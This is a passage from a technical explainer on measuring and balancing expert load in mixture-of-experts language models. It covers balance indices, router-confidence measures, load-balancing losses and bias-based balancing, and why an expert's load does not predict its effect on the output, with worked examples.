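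The pooled value also depends on the mixture. With three times as much code as prose, Jain's index in the example is 0.8 instead of 1, though the router has not changed. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, derive the general rule for models that process images and text. If $a$ is the fraction of image tokens, the pooled load is $a\,q^{I} + (1-a)\,q^{T}$, where $q^I$ and $q^T$ are the loads of image and text tokens alone. This is linear in $a$, so the squared CV is quadratic:

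$$\text{CV}^2(a) = \text{CV}^2(a^*) + \kappa\,(a-a^*)^2, \qquad \kappa = N\sum_i \left(q_i^I - q_i^T\right)^2,$$

where $a^*$ is the mixture with the most even load. In the code and prose example, $\kappa$ is 4 and $a^*$ is 1/2, so the squared CV at three quarters code is 4 × 1/16 = 0.25.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a Qwen vision-language model after splitting each of its feed-forward layers into four experts with k = 2. They fine-tuned it with a standard load-balancing loss on the pooled tokens. Image and text loads then had a correlation of −0.949, and about 40% of the text assignments would have had to move to other experts to match the image load. These differences largely cancelled in the mixture, whose CV averaged 0.273. The researchers also processed the same 466 requests at five image resolutions, which changed the number of image tokens. The imbalance varied more than fivefold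 and reached 0.351. Using image and text loads measured under one condition, they could predict the imbalance at all five resolutions with a mean error of 0.006. Reporting the two loads separately is therefore more informative than reporting only the pooled CV.

The rarer kind of token can also make up too little of the total to affect the index much. Mustafa and colleagues had between 3 and 17 image tokens for every text token. Their router could bring a standard balancing loss to within 0.5% of its minimum by spreading the image tokens perfectly evenly and dropping all the text tokens. Similarly, in a layer with eight experts, k = 1 and 17 image tokens per text token, Jain's index for the pooled load is 0.98 when the image tokens are spread evenly and all the text tokens go to one expert.

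An uneven load on one kind of text is not necessarily a fault. Qiu, Huang and colleagues recorded expert use by domain in language models in *Demons in the Detail* (2025). In a model trained to balance load over a whole training batch, many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematical text. In a model trained to balance load within much smaller batches, none exceeded 0.15 on mathematics or code. The first model would look worse on a balance index computed only from mathematical text, but this may only mean that some of its experts specialise in mathematics.

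*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) measures specialisation separately from load, using small models trained on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. Its utilisation index, $\sum_i \min(q_i, 1/N)$, varies strongly with the set of tokens counted, so the paper always computes it over the full batch of 64 sequences. It also reports "routing purity", the largest fraction of an expert's tokens that comes from one language, averaged over experts. In the code and prose example, if purity is measured by text type instead of language, pooled utilisation and purity are both 1. If code and prose were each spread evenly across all eight experts, utilisation would still be 1 but purity would be 0.5.

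The right sample depends on the purpose. Wang, Gao and colleagues compute MaxVio once over a whole validation set and once for each training batch. The value over the validation set indicates whether the model uses all its experts, while the value per batch is closer to the processor delay. The gap between the two can depend on the balancing method. When the researchers balanced load with biases, MaxVio kept falling as they counted more tokens per step, but with a load-balancing loss it stopped falling once the batches were large.

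A small batch can look uneven because of chance as well as its subject matter. Comparing it with a random sample of the same number of tokens from many batches can separate the two, because the sample has the same chance variation but mixed content. Qiu and colleagues used such samples in a training loss to test whether the number of tokens or their variety mattered, and found that variety did.

Pooling counts over layers raises a different problem, because experts in different layers are unrelated. Adding up the counts of expert 3 in every layer gives a total that doesn't describe any real expert. Most papers therefore compute an index for each layer and average the results, as Wang, Gao and colleagues do with MaxVio. The average can still hide an unbalanced layer. If a model of Mixtral's shape had 31 perfectly even layers and one completely collapsed layer with a Jain's index of 0.25, its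 average index would be 0.977.

A looped model uses the same experts on every pass, so adding up each expert's counts across passes makes sense. But Wang, Ma and colleagues show that the sum can hide collapse within each pass. Suppose a layer has eight experts with k = 2, and every token goes through it four times. If all tokens use experts 1 and 2 on the first pass, 3 and 4 on the second, and so on, Jain's index is 1 for the pooled counts but 0.25 for each pass, the lowest possible value. The pooled value is the relevant one for starvation, since all experts get plenty of training, but it would be misleading for processor delay, because only two experts are working at any time.

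### Selections or gate weights

A load share counts every selection equally, whatever its gate weight. The alternative is to add up the gate weights each expert receives and apply the same index to the sums. Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2. Half of the tokens select experts 1 and 2 with gate weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half select experts 3 and 4 with 0.5 each. Every expert receives a quarter of the assignments, so MaxVio is 0. The shares of the total gate weight are 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, so MaxVio computed on gate weights is 0.8.

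Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose this weight-based version in a blog post, *The death of z-loss in modern LLMs*. They trained a series of models with about 50 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 1 billion, and examined routing in models with 512 experts per layer. They argue that expert collapse has two forms. Over-specialisation is the familiar routing collapse, which ordinary MaxVio detects. In under-specialisation, all experts get their fair share of tokens but respond to similar ones, so load statistics look balanced even though many experts are nearly interchangeable. In their experiments, early layers were more prone to under-specialisation, and in later layers a minority of experts tended to dominate the gate weights.

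Computing MaxVio from gate weights instead of token counts reveals imbalance in a layer where experts have equal token counts but a few get most of the weight. The weight-based version is also closer to the training signal, because the gate weight scales the gradient that reaches an expert. It is less useful for detecting a router that barely distinguishes between experts. If the router gives all selected experts nearly the same score, each gets a rescaled gate weight of about 1/k, and the two versions of MaxVio give nearly the same value. Both can be near zero in a layer of interchangeable experts, so detecting under-specialisation also calls for a measure of the router's preferences.

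With N = 512 experts and k = 8, the count-based version cannot exceed N/k − 1 = 63, while the weight-based version can approach 511 because one expert can receive nearly all the gate weight. A higher weight-based value is therefore partly due to its wider range. In models that do not rescale gate weights, tokens routed with high confidence also count for more in the sums, because their selected experts have larger probabilities.

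Looking at both assignment counts and gate weights is especially useful in models that balance load with a bias, because the bias does not enter the gate weights and can even out the counts while the weights stay uneven. In a follow-up blog post, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in some layers of Kimi K3 the bias overrides the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens. It occasionally promotes experts that rank below 400th by the router's own scores. Such an expert gets a full assignment in the log, but its gate weight comes from its low unbiased score.

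### Load or confidence

A load record also doesn't show how close each decision was, because an assignment counts the same whether the selected expert scored far above the unselected ones or only slightly above them. Several measures describe the router's confidence, and they can disagree as much as the load indices do. The table compares them on three tokens with eight experts and k = 2. The first token is the worked example from the beginning, with scores of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 and −1. The second has one expert with a score of 4 and seven with 0. The third has two experts with scores of 2 and six with −2.

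| Measure | Worked example | One favourite | Two favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary gap: score of the last selected expert minus that of the first rejected one | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Top-to-median ratio: highest router probability divided by the one at rank N/2 | 4.5 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Top-k margin: highest score minus that of the last selected expert | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of the selected probabilities | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
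| Per-token entropy divided by ln N | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The boundary gap measures how much the router's scores can change before its set of selected experts might change. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that the set stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap, because the last selected expert loses less than half the gap and the first rejected one gains less than half. In the worked example, this limit is 0.25. The token with one favourite has the lowest entropy of the three, but its gap is zero because seven experts tie for second place. Swapping its second expert would usually matter little, because that expert's probability is only 0.016.

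Some papers, such as *ReMoE* (2026), define the gap on probabilities instead of scores. In the worked example, this gap is 0.233 − 0.141 = 0.092. Probabilities shrink as the number of experts grows, so this gap is harder to compare between models than the gap in scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

*MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares training runs in which small rounding differences lead to different models. After 16 steps, the routing decisions that differed between runs had a median margin 380 to 700 times smaller than that of the decisions that stayed the same. The tenth of decisions with the smallest margins differed 65 to 130 times more often than the rest. Later, once the weights had drifted apart, decisions with large margins differed too. A load record from early in training therefore includes some near-ties whose assignments are close to arbitrary,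 and the boundary gap identifies them.

The top-to-median ratio measures more broadly how far the top-scoring expert stands above a typical one. Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced it because it equals 1 when the router scores all experts equally, however many there are. They take its geometric mean over routing decisions. The ratio does not depend on the boundary between selected and rejected experts, so it is 54.6 both for the token with one high-scoring expert and for the token with two. It does depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the worked example would leave the selection unchanged but raise the ratio from 4.5 to 20 and make the gate weights more uneven.

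Li and colleagues use the top-k margin and read a small value as a sign that the selected experts are nearly interchangeable with each other and with the next candidates. A small margin doesn't always imply the latter. The token with two favourites has a margin of 0, but both selected experts are far ahead of the other six. If the boundary gap is also small, a small margin is stronger evidence that the experts are nearly interchangeable, although two experts with similar scores may still compute quite different outputs.

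Qiu and colleagues measure the router's confidence by summing the probabilities of the selected experts. This sum is k/N when the router gives all N experts equal probability and selects k of them. In their models trained to balance load over whole batches, the sum was larger in domains where the load was more concentrated.

Routing confidence can change even when the load barely does. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained models with eight experts per layer that differed only in the number of passes. Between two and eight passes, Jain's index of load balance fell only from 0.921 to 0.908, while the top-to-median ratio fell from 4.15 to 3.36 and the average boundary gap from 0.417 to 0.363.

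The measures give conflicting results for another pair of their models, each with 64 experts and 16 passes, one with separate attention weights for each pass and the other with shared weights. The model with separate weights has the higher top-to-median ratio (8.77 against 8.39) and the larger boundary gap (0.229 against 0.198). But its per-token entropy is also slightly higher (89.4% of the maximum against 89.0%), which would make it the less confident of the two. The entropy difference is small and comes from a single training run per model. The measures can conflict because entropy depends on all 64 probabilities, while the ratio and the gap each depend on only two.

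## Load-balancing losses and what they do to the statistics

Engineers trained most of the routers described so far with a method that evens out the load across experts, usually an extra term in the training objective called a load-balancing loss. These methods act on the same statistics that engineers later use to judge the health of a layer, so it matters which statistic the training targeted and how.

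### Penalising the coefficient of variation

Shazeer and colleagues used two penalties, both of them squared CVs. The first applies to what they call the importance of an expert, the sum of its gate weights over a batch:

$$I_i = \sum_x g_i(x), \qquad L_{\text{importance}} = w_{\text{importance}}\,\text{CV}(I)^2.$$

Each token's gate weights sum to 1 in their model, so the importances add up to the number of tokens T, and the squared CV equals $(N/T^2)\sum_i I_i^2 - 1$. Its derivative with respect to $I_i$ is $2N I_i/T^2$. The penalty therefore pushes down each expert's gate weights in proportion to the total weight that expert receives.

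Experts with equal importance can still receive very different numbers of tokens, so a second penalty has to target the counts. Gradient descent cannot optimize the counts directly because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in the router's weights usually leaves every count unchanged, and occasionally moves a whole token from one expert to another.

Shazeer and colleagues solved this with noise. Their router adds a random number to each score before it selects the top k. For each token and expert, they compute the probability that the expert would be selected if its own noise were drawn again and the other experts' noise stayed the same:

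$$\ell_i(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h_i(x) - t_i(x)}{\sigma_i(x)}\right).$$

Here $h_i$ is the score before noise, $t_i$ is the k-th highest noisy score among the other experts, $\sigma_i$ is the learned size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $h_i = 1.0$, $t_i = 1.5$ and $\sigma_i = 0.5$, the probability is $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$. The token then adds 0.16 to the expert's estimated load, even if it is routed to other experts. Adding these probabilities over the batch gives a smooth estimate of the load, and the second penalty is the squared CV of that estimate. Because the estimate is smooth, an expert that narrowly misses selection receives a gradient that can raise its score.

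The penalties take time to work, so the researchers set the router's weights to zero at the start. Noise alone then chose the experts, and the load began roughly even.

They trained the same model, with 256 experts and k = 4, under six combinations of the two weights:

| Weight on importance | Weight on load | CV of importance | CV of load | Busiest expert's load divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
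| 0 | 0 | 3.04 | 3.01 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.07 |

Either penalty alone prevents collapse, but each mainly evens out the statistic it penalises. With only the importance penalty, the CV of load is almost three times the CV of importance. With only the load penalty, the CV of importance is more than five times the CV of load. An engineer who checked only the penalised statistic would therefore miss the greater imbalance in the other.

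### The product of counts and probabilities

*GShard* (2020), a paper on training very large mixture-of-experts Transformers, dealt with the problem of counts more simply. Its aim was to minimise the mean square of the fractions of tokens that the experts receive. This is again the squared CV in another form, since $N\sum_i q_i^2 = 1 + \text{CV}^2$. In each square, it kept one factor as a count and replaced the other with the mean router probability, which has a usable slope. Fedus and colleagues adopted the idea for the Switch Transformer, where k = 1:

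$$L = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, $P_i$ is the mean router probability for that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The values tried for $\alpha$ were powers of ten from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the value chosen was 0.01. The loss equals $\alpha$ when the load and the probabilities are both even.

Papers scale this loss differently, which affects comparisons of logged values. If each token goes to k experts, the fractions $f_i$ add up to k, so the even value becomes $k\alpha$. Wang, Gao and colleagues divide the counts by k, which keeps it at $\alpha$. *GShard* multiplies by 1/N instead of N, and it counts only each token's first choice because its algorithm computes the loss before assigning second experts. With 64 experts, an even load gives 1 in the Switch formula and 1/4,096 in GShard's, before multiplying by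 the strength. The formulas below use load shares $q_i$, so the even value is $\alpha$ for any k.

The gradient shows how the loss works. Since the counts act as constants, only $P_i$ carries a gradient, and $P_i$ is the average of $p_i(x)$ over T tokens. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i(x)} = \frac{\alpha N q_i}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T}\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the utilisation ratio. The loss pushes down every probability in proportion to that expert's count. Probabilities must sum to 1, however, so they cannot all fall. Passing the gradient through the softmax gives its effect on the scores:

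$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i(x)} = \frac{\alpha}{T}\,p_i(x)\left(u_i - \bar u(x)\right), \qquad \bar u(x) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,u_j.$$

The bracket is the difference between an expert's load and the average load of all experts, weighted by this token's probabilities. Training lowers the scores of experts above the average and raises those below it. When the counts are equal, every $u_i$ and $\bar u(x)$ equal 1, so the loss gradient is zero for every token. The loss therefore does not flatten the probabilities of a confident router whose tokens are already spread evenly across experts.

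Suppose that, for the token in the first worked example, expert 3 has 2.4 times its fair share and the other seven experts have 0.8. Then $\bar u(x)$ is 1.42 and, leaving out the factor $\alpha/T$, the gradient is 0.379 for expert 3, −0.144 for expert 6 and −0.012 for expert 7. Experts 6 and 7 are equally underused, but the loss raises the score of expert 6 about 12 times as strongly because the router gives it a larger probability. Any single token therefore raises the score of an expert with a very small probability only slightly, but it does so even if no token selects that expert, in which case the ordinary gradient never reaches it.

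Each score is the dot product of a token's vector and the expert's row in the router matrix. The balancing gradient on a row is therefore a weighted sum over all tokens in the batch, including those the expert never processes. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that, as a side effect, rows of the router matrix were nearly three times more similar to each other in a model trained with the Switch loss than in one balanced by biases alone. The balancing loss may not account for the entire difference, because the model trained with it also had a router z-loss, which discourages large scores by penalising the squared logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

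### A balanced loss value with a collapsed load

The value of this loss is a poor measure of balance. Subtracting the even value from each factor gives, without $\alpha$,

$$N\sum_i q_i P_i = 1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - 1)(N P_i - 1).$$

The loss exceeds 1 by the covariance between the experts' loads and their mean probabilities. If every mean probability is 1/N, the loss is 1 for any load.

Near-ties can produce this case. In the earlier example of a layer with four experts and k = 1, expert 1 has a probability of 0.2503 for every token and the others have 0.2499, so expert 1 receives every token. The loss is 4 × 0.2503 = 1.0012, barely above its balanced value of 1, while MaxVio is 3, the highest possible in this layer.

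The gradient still reflects the imbalance, because it contains the counts. For expert 1, the factor $p_i(x)(u_i - \bar u(x))$ is 0.25 × (4 − 1.0) = 0.75, which is a strong downward push. In this state the loss is still useful for training but not for monitoring. The push may not settle the load, though, because the margins are so small that one step can send all the tokens to another expert. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) links such near-ties to redundancy, because experts whose tokens keep switching between them end up processing similar sets of tokens.

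Most layers are less extreme, but the router's confidence still affects the value. *Training MoE Right* gives an example with eight tokens and four experts, whose load shares are 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The loss is 1.28. If the router had put all its probability on the selected experts, each $P_i$ would equal $q_i$, and the same assignments would give a loss of $1 + \text{CV}^2 = 1.88$. A falling balancing loss can therefore mean that the router has become less confident while each token still goes to the same expert as before. The explainer still favors this loss over a penalty on the entropy of the mean probabilities. In its example, that entropy is only 0.076 below the maximum of 1.386, even though one expert receives no tokens.

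The loss can fall below its balanced value of 1. Fedus and colleagues describe it as minimised under a uniform distribution, and *MoETTA* (2025) offers a proof that with k = 1 it is never below 1. A layer with three experts provides a counterexample to both. Suppose half the tokens have routing probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the other half have 0, 0.499 and 0.501. Experts 1 and 3 each receive half the tokens, and expert 2 receives none. The mean probabilities are 0.170, 0.4145 and 0.4155, so the loss is 3 × (0.5 × 0.170 + 0.5 × 0.4155) = 0.88. The expert with the highest probability for a token always has a probability of at least 1/N for that token, but its mean over the whole batch can be much lower, as with expert 1 here. Engineers monitoring balance should therefore log the token counts themselves.

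### Steering the selection with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues removed the penalty from the training objective altogether. Their router gives each expert a bias $b_i$, initially zero, and selects the k experts with the highest values of $s_i(x) + b_i$, where $s_i(x)$ is the score after the sigmoid. The gate weights use $s_i(x)$ alone. After each batch, the training program compares every expert's count $c_i$ with the mean count $\bar c$ and moves its bias by a fixed step $\delta$:

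$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \delta\,\text{sign}(\bar c - c_i).$$

The rule makes overloaded experts slightly harder to select and underloaded ones slightly easier. It uses only counts from past batches, because if the current text influenced its own routing, later words could affect how the model processes earlier ones. The model could then use information about the next word while learning to predict it.

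Suppose a token scores an overloaded expert 0.1 higher than an underloaded one. With $\delta$ = 0.001, each batch lowers the overloaded expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the other's by the same amount. The gap narrows by 0.002 per batch, so the token switches after about 50 batches. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that a step of 0.0001 left the load uneven early in training, and that 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later. In their tests, changing each bias in proportion to the size of the error lowered MaxVio from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040.

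MaxVio over a validation set was 0.04 with biases in both of their model sizes. With a load-balancing loss of strength 0.001, it was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger. But the ranking depends on the strength of the loss. In *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Han and Zhong (2026) chose the strength of each method by validation loss, which gave the balancing loss a strength of 1. The average deviation from an even load was then 0.074 with the loss and 0.089 with the original bias rule. Hou and Yurtsever raised the strength of the loss from 0.01 to 0.4, and the load stayed less even than under either of two bias-based methods.

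Han and Zhong treat routing as an assignment problem to explain why the bias rule works. The ideal assignment would maximise the total score of the selected experts while giving each token k experts and each expert exactly kT/N tokens. Solving this exactly in every layer for every batch would take too long. A standard approach in optimisation is to replace the condition on the experts with penalties for violating it. The biases act as these penalties with the sign reversed. Given the biases, the best choice for each token is the k experts with the highest biased scores. The update adjusts the biases once per batch instead of repeating until they settle.

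Under the update rule, each expert counts as overloaded, exactly balanced or underloaded. If the scores are fixed and a token swaps one expert for another between two batches, the new expert was in a less loaded category than the old one. The old expert had the higher biased score before the update, and the new one has it afterwards. Only the biases changed, so the new expert's bias must have risen relative to the old one's, and under the update rule this happens only if the new expert was in a less loaded category.

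Han and Zhong also prove that, for small enough steps, every expert's load eventually comes within N − 1 tokens of the even load and stays there. In their experiments, a batch has 262,144 tokens, N is 64 and k is 6, so the even load is 24,576 tokens and the bound is 63 tokens, or 0.26% of the even load. With a batch of 1,024 tokens, the same bound would be 66% of the even load.

However, the theorem's "small enough" is a strict condition. Each token has a gap between its scores for any two experts, and the step must be less than half the smallest difference between two tokens' gaps. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps lie between −1 and 1, and among 262,144 tokens at least two must have gaps within 0.000008 of each other. The step would therefore have to be below 0.000004, less than 1/250 of the 0.001 used in practice. At that rate, the token in the example above would need more than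 13,000 batches to switch. The theorem explains the direction in which the method works, but it does not guarantee the balance that engineers see with the larger step.

The second part of their theory replaces the fixed scores with new random scores for every batch and uses a step that shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n batches. The expected regret, which is the accumulated shortfall compared with using the best fixed biases from the start, then grows only logarithmically with the number of batches. This result doesn't cover the original rule either, because that rule has a constant step.

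The method is often called "auxiliary-loss-free" and adds no gradient of its own, but its bias still affects which experts process a token and therefore which experts are trained on it.

The bias method is now common in large open-weight models. According to Han and Zhong, DeepSeek used it to train both V3 and V4, and the router of Kimi K3 also selects experts with a correction bias. The older loss is still used. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls it a standard remedy, and *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) used auxiliary losses to train all the designs it compares.

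### Which tokens the penalty covers

A balancing method also has to specify the set of tokens over which the load should be even. Large training runs divide each batch into micro-batches, small groups of texts that different processors handle in parallel. Qiu and colleagues point out that common training software computes the loss within each micro-batch and then averages over the M micro-batches:

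$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} N\sum_i q_i^{(j)} P_i^{(j)}.$$

A micro-batch may contain only a few texts, often from one domain. A loss computed on each micro-batch can therefore push the router to spread the tokens of a single computer program over all experts. An alternative replaces the micro-batch's load shares $q_i^{(j)}$ with those of the whole batch, $\bar q_i$. Since the loss is linear in the probabilities, averaging it over micro-batches gives exactly the loss for the whole batch, $N\sum_i \bar q_i \bar P_i$. The processors need to exchange only N counts per layer, not the probabilities.

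The difference between the two losses is

$$L_{\text{micro}} - L_{\text{global}} = \frac{N}{M}\sum_{j}\sum_i \left(q_i^{(j)} - \bar q_i\right)\left(P_i^{(j)} - \bar P_i\right).$$

This extra term penalises variation in each expert's load between micro-batches. In the earlier layer, code uses experts 1 to 4 and prose uses experts 5 to 8. If the router is fully confident, the loss is 2 in a micro-batch of code and 2 in one of prose, but 1 for both together. Balancing within micro-batches would therefore break up a specialisation that balancing over the whole batch preserves.

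When there are too few processors to handle a whole batch at once, the program works through it in several rounds before updating the weights. Qiu and colleagues then keep a running total of the counts, use it in each round, and reset it after the update. The balancing loss still covers fewer tokens in the first rounds than in the last.

They also switched methods during training. A model that changed from micro-batch to whole-batch balancing quickly reached about the same balancing loss as one that had used the whole batch from the start. When a model changed from whole-batch to micro-batch balancing, the loss jumped and then fell slowly. Part of each change follows from the definition, since the same router usually has a lower loss when it is calculated over the whole batch. The slow decline after the second switch is better evidence that micro-batch balance is the stricter requirement,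 because the router had to change its assignments to meet it.

Balancing over the whole batch can leave individual processors with uneven work. In Qiu and colleagues' largest model, which has 43 billion parameters, a training step took 1.64 seconds with whole-batch balancing instead of 1.55. They attribute about one percentage point of the 5.8% slowdown to communication and most of the rest to local imbalance. Adding a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main loss's weight reduced the time to 1.59 seconds.

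The counts in the bias method can also come from a micro-batch or from the whole batch, and DeepSeek-V3 used the whole batch. Knowing which balancing method a model used is therefore not enough to predict its load on one kind of text.

### Balancing the expected probabilities

Chen and colleagues go further and aim for balance over the entire training distribution. Their method, φ-balancing, minimises $\phi(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ denotes the expected router probabilities over that distribution. The function $\phi$ must be strictly convex and symmetric across experts, so its only minimum is at equal probabilities. The sum of squares and the negative entropy both qualify.

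Nobody can compute $\bar p$ exactly, and the average P over one batch is a biased substitute. For the sum of squares,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i P_i^2\Big] = \sum_i \bar p_i^{\,2} + \sum_i \text{Var}(P_i).$$

The variance term penalises differences between batches, much like the extra term in the micro-batch loss. Chen and colleagues avoid it by keeping a running average $m$ of the batch probabilities and using the slope of $\phi$ at $m$ as a price for each expert:

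$$m \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,m + \eta P, \qquad L = \alpha N \sum_i \phi'_i(m)\,P_i.$$

As in the Switch loss, the gradient flows only through $P_i$. When $\phi$ is half the sum of squares, the coefficient on $P_i$ is $m_i$, and the only change from the Switch loss is that a running average of probabilities replaces the count. When $\phi$ is negative entropy, the coefficient is $\ln m_i + 1$. This is 0.69 higher for an expert at twice its fair share than for one at its fair share, and 2.30 lower for an expert at a tenth of its fair share, so the push towards underused experts is much stronger than the push away from overused ones. Under the sum of squares, these differences are about equal in size. Chen and colleagues got their best results with negative entropy.

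The running average covers fewer batches than the stated aim suggests. The best reported trade-off was with $\eta$ between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.65, the two latest batches carry 88% of the weight, so in practice the method balances over little more than two batches.

φ-balancing works on probabilities and ignores counts, which is a bigger limitation for anyone reading load statistics. In the near-tie with four experts, the Switch gradient contains utilisation ratios of 4 and 0, while the entropy prices, multiplied by N, differ by only 0.006. φ-balancing would therefore make almost no correction, even though one expert receives every token. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that uses a running average of counts, which would respond to this imbalance, and found about the same validation loss.

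Comparing different functions $\phi$, they report a MaxVio of 0.104 for negative entropy and 0.610 for the sum of squares. They compute this MaxVio from the mean router probabilities, which the method penalises, so it can be low while the counts are uneven. Their plots of the Gini coefficient and of the highest and lowest expert load are better evidence, and φ-balancing also does better than the Switch loss on these measures. They broke the load down by domain in two layers, where φ-balancing gave the experts sharper domain preferences than the Switch loss did, but a mildly uneven load.

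### Reading a statistic that training has targeted

Suppose a training method holds MaxVio below 0.1 whether the experts have learned distinct functions or are near copies of each other. A reading of 0.05 is then about equally likely in both cases, so it barely helps distinguish them. It does show that the method worked and that no expert is short of tokens. The same reading would be more informative about the router if training had used no balancing, because unbalanced routers tend to collapse.

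*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) distinguishes how much each expert is used from what it learns. It proves that, for k = 1, experts can be strongly specialised, meaning that they respond to orthogonal directions, and still have a perfectly even load. Identical experts can also have a perfectly even load, as the earlier case of hash routing showed.

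*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested a balancing penalty on data generated from a known mixture of linear functions. It fitted 16 experts and penalised uneven average router probabilities. A mild penalty raised the effective number of experts to about 7.0 when the true components were equally common and 5.4 when they were not, without changing the share of successful fits. Stronger penalties could lower that share, even with equally common components. The paper concludes that higher utilisation is not a proxy for better training. Language models are far more complicated, but this example shows that a penalty can improve the statistic without improving the fit.

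A balancing penalty can also reduce how much information the routing carries about the text. Hou and Yurtsever measured the mutual information between a text's domain and the selected expert. When they raised the strength of the balancing loss from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.4, the load became more even and the mutual information fell each time. Both bias-based methods kept more mutual information at a more even load. Two models with similar load statistics can therefore differ in how much their routing depends on the text, partly because of how they were trained.

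In a model trained for balance, an uneven load is more informative than an even one because it appears despite the balancing. The penalty may have been too weak, or the model may have a strong tendency to route tokens to certain experts. The measured text may also differ from the batches over which training balanced the load, for example when the load is measured on code alone but was balanced over mixed batches.

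For models that use routing biases, engineers can recompute the expert selection with all biases set to zero and compare it with the original routing, as Hou and Yurtsever do. If the load is even with the biases but heavily concentrated without them, the router's own scores still favour a few experts, and the biases produce the even counts.

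## Why an expert's load does not determine its effect on the output

Load would be a limited guide to an expert's effect even if training did nothing to balance load across experts. The harm from deleting an expert depends on how many tokens are routed to it and how much worse the model does on each of those tokens without it, and load measures only the number of tokens.

### Exposure times effect

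Suppose T tokens pass through a layer, and let $\Delta\ell_i(x)$ be the change in the model's loss on token $x$ when an engineer deletes expert i. If the deletion affects only the tokens that select the expert, the average change over all tokens is

$$\Delta L_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x:\,i\in S(x)} \Delta\ell_i(x) = f_i\,d_i, \qquad f_i = k q_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the expert's exposure, the fraction of tokens routed to it, and $d_i$ is its per-token effect, the mean loss change on those tokens. Exposure is k times the load share because each token is assigned to k experts. A load record gives $f_i$ exactly but contains no information about $d_i$.

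Language-model losses are usually in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the loss on a token rises by 0.05 nat, the model's probability for the correct next token falls by about 5%, while a rise of 0.001 nat lowers it by about 0.1%.

Suppose a layer has the shape of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with N = 128 and k = 8, so that an even load would give each expert 6.25% of the tokens. Expert A processes 20% of the tokens and has a mean effect of 0.001 nat on them, so deleting it has a mean effect of 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 nat across all tokens. Expert B processes only 1% of the tokens but has a mean effect of 0.05 nat on them, so deleting it has a mean effect of 0.0005 nat across all tokens. Deleting B therefore has 2.5 times the effect of deleting A, even though B has a twentieth of A's load. Hou and Yurtsever would count B as under-trained because its utilisation ratio is 0.16.

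Load ranks these two experts in the wrong order because the one with a twentieth of the load has 50 times the effect per token. The per-token effect can also be negative, in which case the model predicts better without the expert.

### What determines the effect on one token

The simplest deletion sets the expert's output to zero and leaves the rest of the layer as it was. The layer output then changes by $-g_i(x)E_i(x)$. If this change is small, the loss changes by approximately

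$$\Delta\ell_i(x) \approx g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\right\rVert \cos\theta_i(x),$$

where $\theta_i(x)$ is the angle between the expert's output and the direction in which a small change to the layer output would lower the loss fastest. The effect therefore depends on the gate weight, the length of the output vector, how sensitive the loss is to this layer's output, and whether the vector points in a useful direction. None of these has to increase with load.

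Even when a token's assignments and gate weights stay the same, which of two experts matters more can depend on which direction of the output vector later layers use. In the first worked example, expert 3 contributes 0.622 × (1, −2) and expert 6 contributes 0.378 × (4, 1). If later layers use only the first entry of the vector, expert 6 matters more, at 1.51 against 0.62. If they use only the second entry, expert 3 matters more, at 1.24 against 0.38 in absolute value.

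The approximation leaves out redundancy. Permanently deleting an expert whose contribution was large and useful may still do little harm if another expert would supply nearly the same vector.

### The gate-weighted output norm

Gate weight and output length are easy to record while a model runs. Their product is the gate-weighted output norm,

$$c_i(x) = g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2,$$

which is the length of the vector that expert i adds to the layer output.

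Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, use this norm to find out what individual experts do. For each expert, they collect the 20 texts in which the norm reaches its highest values on any token, then have a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. They consider the gate weight insufficient for choosing the texts, because a selected expert's output may still be close to zero. For example, an expert with a gate weight of 0.6 and an output of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. If the same expert has a gate weight of 0.2 and an output of length 5 on another token, it adds a vector of length 1. Ranking by gate weight would put the first token higher, though the expert adds a much larger vector on the second.

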